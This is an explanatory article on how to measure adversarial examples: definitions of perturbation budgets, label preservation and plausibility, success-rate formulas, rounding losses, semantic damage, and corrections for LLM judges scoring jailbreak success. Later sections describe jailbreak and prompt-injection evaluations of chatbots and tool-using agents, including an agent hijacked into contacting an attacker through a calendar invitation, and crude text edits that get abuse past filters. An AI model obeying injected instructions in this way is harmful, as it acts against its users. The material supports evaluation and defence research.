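# How to Measure the Quality of Adversarial Examples

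## What an adversarial example is and what it has to pass for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the interest in adversarial examples to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They changed the pixels of correctly classified images so slightly that people saw no difference, but a neural network gave the new images a different label. Researchers have since built adversarial examples out of text, sound, malware and network traffic. Researchers use adversarial examples to look for security holes, test software before release and produce extra training data.

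An attack is a procedure that produces adversarial examples, and the victim model is the model it is meant to fool. Papers that propose attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack changes the model's output as intended. This rate can be high even when the examples are poor. The alteration may change the input's correct label, or it may mangle the input so badly that nobody would take it for a real photograph or email.

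### Perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function f that assigns a label to an input x, for instance one of ten digits to an image of handwriting. A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel, and the altered image is x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest size the attack may give δ under a stated measure, usually a norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that change.

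A toy classifier adds the first and third pixels of a four-pixel image, subtracts the second and fourth, and outputs "A" if the total exceeds 0.30 and "B" otherwise. For the image (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40), the total is 0.20, so the output is "B". Raising the first and third pixels by 0.03 and lowering the other two by 0.03 brings the total to 0.32 and changes the output to "A". This perturbation has an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. Raising only the first pixel by 0.06 gives a perturbation with the same L2 norm and twice the L∞ norm, but the total reaches only 0.26 and the output stays "B". An epsilon, the limit on a perturbation's size, therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which norm it refers to.

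The effect grows with the number of pixels. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.03 still gives an L∞ norm of 0.03, but the L2 norm is 0.84. In a classifier like the toy one, these changes could shift the total by 23.52. Real classifiers are more complicated, so an attack has to search for a harmful direction. Many attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction where small pixel changes most quickly increase the model's loss, a numerical penalty for wrong answers.

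### Why a changed prediction is ambiguous

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a handwritten "3", an attack alters the image, and the classifier now outputs "8". If people still see a 3, the classifier has made a mistake. If the attack has redrawn the strokes until people read an 8, the classifier is correct, and a success rate that includes this case overstates its errors. A classifier that still outputs "3" for the redrawn digit is wrong, even though its unchanged label counts as robustness in the results.

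Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the problem with a labelling oracle O, an idealised judge that returns the true label of any input, or a "garbage class" if the input has none. In practice a group of people stands in for it. On the broadest definition, x′ is adversarial when someone has created it so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Because consulting people is slow, researchers usually start from a correctly classified x and substitute two conditions that a computer can check:

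f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The substitution is sound only if every perturbation within the budget leaves the true label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues found that this condition can fail. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, which is within the L0 budgets that papers typically report. They also replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm only made the original photograph grainy, so the norm does not show whether the object has changed. Choosing a better distance is not an easy fix. They proved that constructing one under which same-label inputs always lie closer than different-label inputs is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

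An earlier definition, from *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2017), requires the classifier's output to change while an oracle's judgment stays the same. The oracle need not be human. For a malicious PDF, it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and records whether it still does harm.

### Five separate criteria

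Model error means that the output is wrong for the input in its current form. On its own, this is a very weak requirement, because a classifier returns one of its labels for any input of the right dimensions. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) give the example of an animal classifier that labels a picture of a car as an animal. The output is wrong, but the car lacks domain membership, meaning that people do not recognise it as the kind of thing the model is meant to handle.

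A 3 redrawn as a clean 8 has domain membership because it is still a digit. It fails on label preservation, which requires that people would still give the altered input its original correct label. The classifier may also get it wrong, for example by labeling it a 5, so model error and label preservation have to be checked separately.

An input is plausible if whoever or whatever receives it would accept it as genuine. A photograph of a dog with garish digital changes can be implausible because it looks unreal, yet keep its label because everyone still calls it a dog. Imperceptibility is stricter still, because it requires that people cannot tell that the input has been altered. A holiday photograph with an obvious colour filter is plausible, because people accept edited snapshots as real photographs, but anyone can see the editing.

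Passing a stricter criterion does not guarantee passing the weaker ones. The redrawn 8 may be plausible, even indistinguishable from an ordinary 8, but it has still lost its label. A well-designed question can test more than one criterion at once. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), human assessors chose among the ten digits and the option "Not a handwritten digit". Assessors who chose that option judged the image to be outside the domain, while those who chose a digit showed whether the image had kept its label.

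Papers use the word "validity" for different criteria. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it some label from the task (domain membership). In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) call a text valid if it keeps the original's class label (label preservation). A 3 that has become a clear 8 is valid in the first sense but not the second. Riccio and Tonella report that 84% of generated images were valid according to automated checks, but this figure doesn't show how many kept their labels, which they measured separately.

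### Two formal definitions

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition in which the attacker's goal and the constraints can vary. Take a model F and an input x that F predicts correctly. A goal function G(F, x′) is true if the altered input x′ achieves the attacker's aim. That aim can be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), while an attack on a translation system might aim to change every word of the output. Constraints C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are each true or false for the pair of original and altered input. The attack succeeds when G and all the constraints are true.

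For text, Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of constraint and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates semantics because it changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" violates grammaticality. Heavy misspelling, including "5umm3r's" for "summer's", violates overlap, which limits how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but violates non-suspicion, because a reader may well suspect that someone has tampered with the line. Non-suspicion is close to plausibility. Preserving semantics usually preserves the correct label, but not always. For example, if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

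This scheme usefully separates the search for an adversarial example from the standards the example must meet. Two success rates are comparable only if the constraints behind them match. Morris and colleagues saw one attack's rate fall by more than 70 percentage points once they tightened its constraints to fit human judgement. Researchers must still choose the constraints themselves. If G is only "the label changed" and no constraint requires the correct label to stay the same, the redrawn 8 counts as a success.

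Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, fill in the slots for "unrestricted" attacks on images, which ignore pixel norms and may, for example, recolour a wall. They assume that the original x has exactly one correct label and that the model f gets it right. Write P_H(y | x) for the distribution of labels y that human annotators give to x, and R_H(x) for a human rating of how modified x looks. An altered image x′ must then meet three conditions:

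1. Semantic preservation: argmax P_H(y | x) = argmax P_H(y | x′). The label people most often choose is the same before and after.
2. Attack success: f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′). The model disagrees with the label people most often choose for the altered image.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, with x drawn from the source distribution. On average, people rate altered images as looking modified to about the same degree as originals, within a tolerance Δ.

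The opening assumption rules out two false successes. Without it, an attacker could submit an original image that the model already misclassified, or push the model from one acceptable label to another and count a correct answer as an error. The second condition compares the model's answer with how people read the altered image, so a model that answers "8" has not failed if people also read the altered digit as an 8.

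The third condition compares an altered picture with the collection the originals come from, so the picture need not be photographically perfect. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains old, badly lit and low-resolution pictures, and an altered picture with the same flaws can pass. Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 in their human study. Their definition requires imperceptibility, which gives every attack the same test but excludes any attack that works despite being noticed.

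### How the purpose selects the criteria

Whether that exclusion makes sense depends on what the examples are for. Gilmer and colleagues, writing about security, sort attackers by what they are free to submit. An attacker limited to an indistinguishable perturbation starts from a random input and may make only changes that no person could detect. One limited to a content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given input but may change it visibly, as long as, say, a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person. An attacker who only needs a non-suspicious input has no starting input and can build anything that looks real. A content-constrained input must carry a payload, such as an advertisement or working malicious code, while an unconstrained input can be anything.

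Their scenarios show that what an adversarial input must look or sound like depends on who will see or hear it. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past a copyright detector. The fight has to remain watchable, but the viewers are on the pirate's side and tolerate cropping or a refilmed television screen. In a second scenario, a group whose faces are on a blacklist tries to enter an area where guards patrol beside the cameras. The guards do not know the banned faces, so any disguise will do if it resembles a real and mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, even that limit disappears. A recording that makes a voice assistant unlock a security system needs to sound innocent only if somebody is in the room and the device does not read the command back. Spammers and malware authors have to deliver their payload. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face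 recognition does not have to fool any human observer.

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and in 2018 they found no compelling one. Subtlety can help an attacker go undetected for longer, but an attacker who cannot be subtle may still succeed. Yet well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker roughly restricted to indistinguishable changes, who starts from a random image and must keep the perturbation within a norm budget. The usual justification was a doctored stop sign that makes self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the same attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning.

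They supported the argument with a small experiment on a well-known MNIST defence that had withstood many attacks within an L∞ budget of 0.3. When they changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit legible, the defence was 0% robust. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, taking a median of six queries to cause an error. Robustness within the norm budget therefore gave no protection against the pirate's kind of attack.

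Small norm budgets are better justified outside security. If a change below some size never alters the class, every point within that distance of a labelled image has the same label, so a computer can score the model on huge numbers of inputs that nobody has labelled. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a reason for basic research, and note that the norm-bounded problem began as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate.

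In functional testing, a developer wants to know whether a system will work on the inputs it meets in use, whether or not an adversary exists. Riccio and Tonella consider faint pixel noise more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, since little apart from a faulty camera produces it naturally. For functional testing, it is most important that the inputs belong to the system's domain, because an animal classifier's failure on a picture of a car shows nothing about its quality. Making a change imperceptible has no benefit, and large changes are useful if they reach parts of the domain that the existing test images miss. The tester also needs to know the correct label for each image. Test generators usually assume that the original label still applies, but if a change turns a digit into what people agree is an 8, the image could still be a good test once it is relabeled "8".

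An adversarial example used as training data should improve the model trained on it. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) criticize research on adversarial text for mixing up security, evaluation, explanation and data augmentation. They would keep perturbations small for augmentation, where quality matters. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) judged synthetic attacks by how well models trained on them handled later attacks written by people. They found that neither a high success rate nor low label noise predicted the benefit, which gives reason to doubt that proxies such as small perturbations are enough.

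### Does the input have to look genuine?

The sharpest disagreement is over whether adversarial text in security research must be plausible. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that examples that lose their meaning or look unnatural are not relevant threats, because fake news, phishing and hate speech are aimed at human readers and must work on them as well as get past a filter. In one of their examples, an attack swapped names such as "Donald Hobo" into a fake news item. The detector missed it, but a reader would be unlikely to believe it. In a later post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi compares a lottery scam that begins "You have win the lottery" with a fluent version and counts only the fluent one as a true threat.

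Chen and colleagues consider someone who wants to post abuse on a platform with an automatic filter. The post has to get through and still be offensive. Inserting a space, writing "foo1ish" for "foolish" or adding a few friendly words at the end does both, and it does not matter that everyone can see the trick. They therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the malicious meaning and using few queries above small perturbations and fluent text. They built an attack called ROCKET from simple edits like these. On a hate-speech dataset it succeeded in 72.4% of attempts, with about 19 queries each. TextFooler, a widely used attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded in 10.4%, with about 78 queries each. On a spam dataset ROCKET succeeded in only 1.1% of attempts, and no rival attack did better than 2.2%. The case for crude attacks is thus much stronger for abusive posts than for spam, and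 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants when they read naturally.

Evidence about real attackers supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports abundant real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection, where the most practical attacks are blind changes that require neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it. This is evidence against the finely optimised perturbation as a model of real attacks, but it does not show that plausibility is unnecessary, because a simple attack, such as a well-written phishing email, can produce a convincing input without gradients. Sinha and colleagues address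 plausibility more directly, saying that real adversaries make much larger edits than synthetic attacks do and don't have to write fluent or grammatical text.

Both camps require label preservation, so hate speech that no longer strikes anyone as hateful is a failure for Dyrmishi and colleagues and for Chen and colleagues. They disagree about how the text should read, and there they have different victims in mind. The text has to be plausible only if the attack needs a person to believe it or let it pass. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) mentions fake product reviews and phishing emails, which are useless once the reader sees through them. Morris and colleagues mention readers of an illegally copied PDF, who know that someone has altered the file and do not care. Requiring plausibility of every attack would therefore exclude attacks that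 work.

Where plausibility does apply, the standard depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence that is plausible in a kindergartner's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper. Plausibility is also a matter of degree. Tonni and colleagues compare two altered versions of a film review. One has "gaced" for "graced", which a reader could take for a typo. The other changes "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies", which is much harder to explain as a mistake.

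The table gives the minimum criteria for each purpose. "Model error" always means that the model gives a wrong answer for the altered input, as judged by people or another trusted check.

| Purpose | Required criteria |
|---|---|
| Security, where no person can stop the attack or those who see it do not mind (pirated streams, abusive posts) | Model error; label preservation, including any payload |
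| Security, where a person must believe the input or let it pass (phishing, fake reviews, disguises) | Model error; label preservation; plausibility to that person |
| Security, where the attacker may submit anything (a stolen phone) | Model error |
| Functional testing | Model error; domain membership; a known correct label, which may be a new one |
| Training data | A correct label; measured benefit to the retrained model |
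| Basic research on sensitivity to small changes | Model error; label preservation; a stated norm and budget; imperceptibility if the claim is that people cannot see the change |

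## Counting when the model has been fooled

An attack success rate is a fraction, and papers differ over which inputs belong in its denominator. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, include only the inputs that the victim model classified correctly before the attack. Take N test inputs x with correct labels y, a classifier f and altered inputs x′. If f is right about M of the originals, the success rate of an untargeted attack is

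ASR = (number of inputs with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) / M.

*LimeAttack* (2023), which proposes an attack on text classifiers, divides by the whole dataset:

ASR = (number of inputs with f(x′) ≠ y) / N.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those 800. The first formula gives 400/800 = 50%. If the classifier is still wrong about the other 200 images, the second gives 600/1,000 = 60%. The extra ten points come from mistakes the classifier was already making. An attack that changed nothing would score 0% by the first formula and 20% by the second. The second formula also makes less accurate models look easier to attack, since that same attack would score 5% against a model with 95% accuracy and 30% against one with 70%.

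*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) excludes the existing errors for this reason. It reports them through a second number, the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. When the budget is stated, this share is called robust accuracy. In the example it is 400/1,000 = 40%, or the original accuracy times the share of attacks that failed (0.8 × 0.5). If a model starts with 50% accuracy and loses a tenth of its correct answers, the attack's success rate is only 10%, but the model's robust accuracy is 45%.

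Some papers report a fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. If the test set includes images the model already misclassifies, this measure counts an attack as successful even when it changes a wrong label to the correct one. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) avoids this problem by testing only on correctly classified images. Some flips occur because the attack changed the image's correct label, and these need a separate check whichever inputs are counted.

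### Targeted attacks and several attacks at once

For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all N inputs, since an attack can also push a misclassified image towards a chosen wrong label. This counts a few images as successes even though the model already gave them the target label before the attack. With ten classes, 80% accuracy and a target drawn at random from the nine wrong labels, this happens for 0.2 × 1/9, or about 2%, of the inputs. Excluding images the model already misclassifies avoids this too.

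The choice of target also affects the rate. Dong and colleagues drew one at random for each image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also reported results for the easiest and hardest target for each input. They note that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the easiest target requires no change in 20% of cases. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) reports both the fooling rate and the targeted success rate. An attack that changes the labels of 90 images out of 100 but produces the chosen label for only 35 has a fooling rate of 90% and a targeted success rate of 35%, so a reader who sees only one of these rates could misjudge the attack.

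When researchers try several attacks on one model, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking each input separately and counting it as fooled if any of the attacks works. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 50 of 100 images, with 20 images in common. An attacker who can try both succeeds on 80 images. Averaging the two rates would give 50% and make the model look much safer than it is.

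### Examples that stop working when saved

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Before a neural network processes the image, software rescales these numbers, often to the range 0 to 1. Most attacks search among the rescaled values and can set a pixel to any value in the range. Saving the result as an ordinary image rounds every pixel to a whole number again, and the rounded image may no longer fool the model, which is known as the discretisation problem.

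The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how this happens. It outputs "A" when its total (first and third pixels minus second and fourth) exceeds 76.5 on the stored scale. The original image has stored values (51, 128, 230, 102) and a total of 51, so the output is "B". An attack that moves each pixel by 6.4 in the direction that raises the total produces (57.4, 121.6, 236.4, 95.6), with a total of 76.6 and an output of "A". Saving the image rounds the values to (57, 122, 236, 96), which lowers the total to 75 and changes the output back to "B".

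This rounding can make many adversarial examples fail, although Carlini and Wagner had described it as a slight loss of quality. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 open-source tools, mostly with default settings, and measured success before and after converting the results to whole-number images. Rounding lowered the success rate of 14 tools, and eight lost more than half of their successes. The table shows some of the results on ImageNet, for which Bu and colleagues used 100 photographs from 100 classes.

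| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carlini–Wagner (L2 version) | 100% | 10% |
| Bandits | 94% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |

The tools attacked different models under different settings, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks. But it shows that a reported 100% success rate may describe images that nobody could save and send. Attacks that look for the smallest change are especially vulnerable to this problem because they tend to stop just past the point where the label flips. BIM, which changes pixels in whole-number steps, lost none of its successes in its original implementation. It lost 90% of them when Bu and colleagues ran it from another toolkit, which afterwards searched for the exact point where the label flipped.

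Some attacks can compensate for the rounding of pixel values to whole numbers by making larger changes or aiming for a more confident wrong answer, but the changes may then be easier to see. Bu and colleagues recommend always measuring success on the rounded image. Rounding is not a problem for printed pictures held up to a camera, though these can fail in other ways.

### Semantic damage

A success rate gives the same weight to every wrong label. Mistaking a beagle for a poodle counts as much as mistaking it for a taxi. Mopuri and colleagues therefore measure semantic damage, meaning how far the new label is in meaning from the old one. They use Wu–Palmer similarity, which compares two words by their positions in a tree of categories such as WordNet, a large database of English words. If c is the most specific category that contains both a and b, then

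Wup(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b)).

In a small tree, let "thing" have depth 1, "animal" and "vehicle" depth 2, "dog" and "car" depth 3, and "beagle", "poodle" and "taxi" depth 4. Beagle and poodle meet at "dog", so their similarity is 2 × 3/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Beagle and taxi meet only at "thing", so theirs is 2 × 1/(4 + 4) = 0.25. Mopuri and colleagues score an attacked image 1 if the similarity between its old and new labels is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, then average the scores over all the images. Suppose an attack on ten beagle pictures changes six labels to "poodle" and two to "taxi". With their threshold of 0.7, the attack has a fooling rate of 80% and a semantic damage score of 20%.

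They tested seven attacks on four image classifiers, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. DeepFool had a high fooling rate, but it and the Carlini–Wagner attack generally did the least semantic damage. DeepFool nearly always swapped the model's first and second choices, and never pushed the original label below third place. Attacks that add one fixed pattern to every picture did more damage because they pushed many pictures towards a small set of labels.

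Only a few mistakes qualify for leniency under the threshold, because about 95% of ImageNet's label pairs have a similarity below 0.7. Objects whose labels are far apart in meaning can still look alike. For example, DeepFool made a model confuse brain coral with jackfruit. Their semantic similarity is only 0.46, but both have a bumpy surface. A large semantic distance therefore does not mean that the attack had to overcome a large visual difference.

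Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, take a simpler approach and sort ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, including one for dogs and one for vehicles. Their attack is designed to produce a label in a different group. Grouping also helps with labels that mean nearly the same thing, such as "screen" and "television", since mistaking one for the other may hardly be an error.

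Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, measure the distance between the correct label and the wrong one as the height of the lowest category in the hierarchy that contains both, and average it over the misclassified images only. This average should be reported with the success rate, because an attack that causes one absurd mistake in a hundred attempts would score very high. In their tests on photographs of living species, one of their own attacks caused the most severe errors but succeeded less often than the others.

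Distance in a category tree is a poor measure of harm when neighbouring categories have very different consequences, as when an edible mushroom is closely related to a poisonous one. Jeanneret and colleagues motivate their measure with a surveillance system, where mistaking "robbing" for "running" is worse than mistaking "playing" for "running", but that ranking depends on the system's purpose as well as the meanings of the words. For a particular use, a table rating the harm of each kind of mistake would be more informative than a general-purpose tree.

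### Adversarial gain

The measures so far need labels. A summary or a translation has no single label to flip, and there may be many correct outputs. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, compare the size of the change in the output with the size of the change in the input:

β = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′).

D_in and D_out are distances chosen for the task. For film reviews, Henderson and colleagues measured the input change with a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning, and the output change as the difference between the model's label probabilities before and after the attack. In a review calling a film "as lively and as fun as it is unapologetically dumb", an attack replaced "dumb" with "ineffective". The input changed by 0.13 and the output by 0.64, giving a gain of about 0.64/0.13 = 4.9. Another attack added "cram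 cheesy" to a sentence praising an actor's best work. The label flipped here too, but the gain was only 1.34. Since "cheesy" may have made the review less favourable, the flip is weaker evidence of a mistake.

As a baseline, Henderson and colleagues also computed the gain for pairs of ordinary reviews. It averaged 0.85, against 13.75 for the attacked reviews. But the uncertainty range around the second figure ran from −1.93 to 25.32, although a ratio of distances cannot be negative. The gain becomes very large when its denominator, the measured input change, is nearly zero. In one news item, an attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel", and the sentence program measured almost no difference. The gain was 4,693.82, mostly because of a shortcoming in the input distance. Counting changed words instead gave a much steadier result, with an average of 0.241 for attacked reviews and 0.018 for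 ordinary ones, but a word count doesn't reflect how much each word matters.

Gain measures instability. A high value is a reason to inspect an output, but someone still has to decide whether it is wrong.

### When a judge decides

For chatbots, a judge usually makes that decision. Researchers give the model a request it should refuse, apply an attack, and count a success if the model complies. Having people read thousands of replies is expensive, so the judge is often another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the judge is only a proxy for the real criterion. A test can be perfectly precise without measuring harm, as it would be if it only checked whether the reply contained the word "hibiscus".

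*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit published in March 2026, checked such judges against people. It used 100 harmful requests, four victim models and five attack methods. A first automated judge picked out the replies that it considered harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the reply would not have worked. By this standard, people found only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

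The audit then tested four other judges on a set of replies that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many came close to that. On replies to unaltered requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one victim model and 58% for another. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the subject of the request. The audit attributes this to distribution shift, meaning that the replies differed from the data developers had used to validate the judges. Attacks can produce garbled replies, each victim model has its own style, and subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. Combining the judges' verdicts did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them were wrong.

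"Coin flip" overstates how unreliable judges are in general. The audit included only replies that one automated judge had already flagged, rightly or wrongly, as successful attacks, so it left out the easy refusals. The result still casts doubt on success rates, because they are calculated from flagged replies.

### Correcting a judged success rate

The audit corrects a reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful:

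corrected rate = reported rate × precision.

If a judge flags 60 of 100 replies and its precision is 0.7, about 60 × 0.7 = 42 are real successes. If a rival attack gets 50 flags with a precision of 0.9, about 45 are real, so the correction reverses the ranking. In one of the audit's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

A judge's precision has to be measured on replies from the attack and victim model being evaluated, because it depends on how common real successes are. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless ones has a precision of 0.9 if half the replies are harmful. If only 5% are harmful, it flags 4.5 real successes and 9.5 false alarms per 100 replies, and its precision falls to 0.32.

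Multiplying by precision leaves out the successes that the judge missed. If five of the 40 unflagged replies were also harmful, the true total would be 47. The audit cannot supply this number, since people rated only flagged replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a fuller correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology. It requires the judge's sensitivity q₁ (the share of harmful replies it flags) and specificity q₀ (the share of harmless replies it passes). As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged share p combines true and false alarms, so if θ is the true success rate,

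p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, q₁ = 42/47 = 0.894 and q₀ = 35/53 = 0.660. The estimate is 0.260/0.554 = 0.47, which recovers the 47 successes.

This correction works badly for inaccurate judges, where it matters most. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is only 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using the same judge error rates for two models can bias the comparison if the judge behaves differently on each.

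Repeated attempts can also inflate the success rate, because many evaluations count a request as a success if the judge flags any one of several replies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and an attack collects 100 replies per request. If the model never complies and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. One attack in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A success rate from one attempt is therefore not comparable to a rate from many. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched success rates to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

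The audit advises collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 0.7, one flagged reply gives a 70% chance of a real success, and three give a 1 − 0.3³ = 97% chance of at least one. That calculation again assumes independent errors, but a judge that mislabels one reply may well mislabel similar ones.

### Agents that act

Some language models work as agents that can send email or edit files, and the software records what they do. Researchers can check this record with fixed rules to see whether an attack succeeded. *COPEX* (2026), a test of models connected to outside tools, scored attacks with both fixed rules and a language-model judge. The average success rate was 76.7% by the rules and 83.3% by the judge, and the judge's figure was higher for all four models. Neither figure is necessarily correct, so a report has to state the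 scoring method.

Fixed rules can miss harm that their designers did not anticipate. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' actions from 0 (no harmful effect) to 6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions), according to whether an action could be undone, reached other people or gave someone new access. One defence cut the success rate from 40% to 0%, but in one test run the agent still contacted the attacker's address through a calendar invitation, a level 4 action. The benchmark missed it because it only checked for an email. Another defence lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three. Those counts are too small to show that the defence makes attacks more harmful, but anyone looking only at the success rate would have missed the increase.

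## Checking that the correct label has not changed

A program can count how often an attack changes a model's answer. To find out whether the correct answer changed too, researchers usually have to ask people what the altered input shows. Small differences in how they ask can change the result by many percentage points.

### Running a label check

Raters should see the altered image without its original. If they see both, they can reuse the original's label, and may mistake a 3 redrawn as an 8 for an odd-looking 3. If the same raters also label the originals, they should label the altered images first.

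The answer form needs a "none of these" option. Without one, raters have to guess at images they can't recognise, and with ten classes, about ten of every 100 such images would seem to have kept their labels by chance. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to list on a form. For its ImageNet pictures, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* offered the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier most often predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects".

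Several raters should judge each image, because one person's mistake can look like a changed label. If each rater is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. The benefit is smaller on blurry images, where raters tend to make the same mistake.

Raters also have to label some clean images, to show how often people get the label wrong without an attack. If they give the expected label to 95% of clean images and 80% of attacked ones, the attack accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points of error on the attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to classify 100 handwritten digits each, half of them unaltered. All the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 clean digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so rater error can explain very little of the disagreement about the altered digits.

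Attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, catch people who click without looking, but they don't measure how often careful people misread a difficult picture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) combined five such questions with three other warning signs: answers given in under a second, different answers when an image came up again, and runs of more than five identical responses. On this basis, it excluded four of 64 participants.

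Finally, researchers need a rule for images on which raters disagree, preferably chosen before they see the answers. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the handwritten-digit study, shows how the choice of rule affects the results. One attack altered a few pixels in each of 100 digits to make people read a different digit. At least 70% of raters agreed on a new label for 48 of the images and on the original label for 34, leaving 18 without consensus. The share that kept their label is 34% if those 18 count as failures and 41% if they are dropped. The paper's headline success rate for the attack is 55%, apparently because it uses the most popular label, however narrow the lead. For a second attack, 14 labels changed under the 70% rule, while the headline rate is 21%.

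### Relabelling the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, applied a label check to a standard robustness test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The test allows an attack to change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 (an L∞ budget of 8/255). They trained a model that set a new record on this test. When attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the model still classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly, a robust accuracy of 73.7%.

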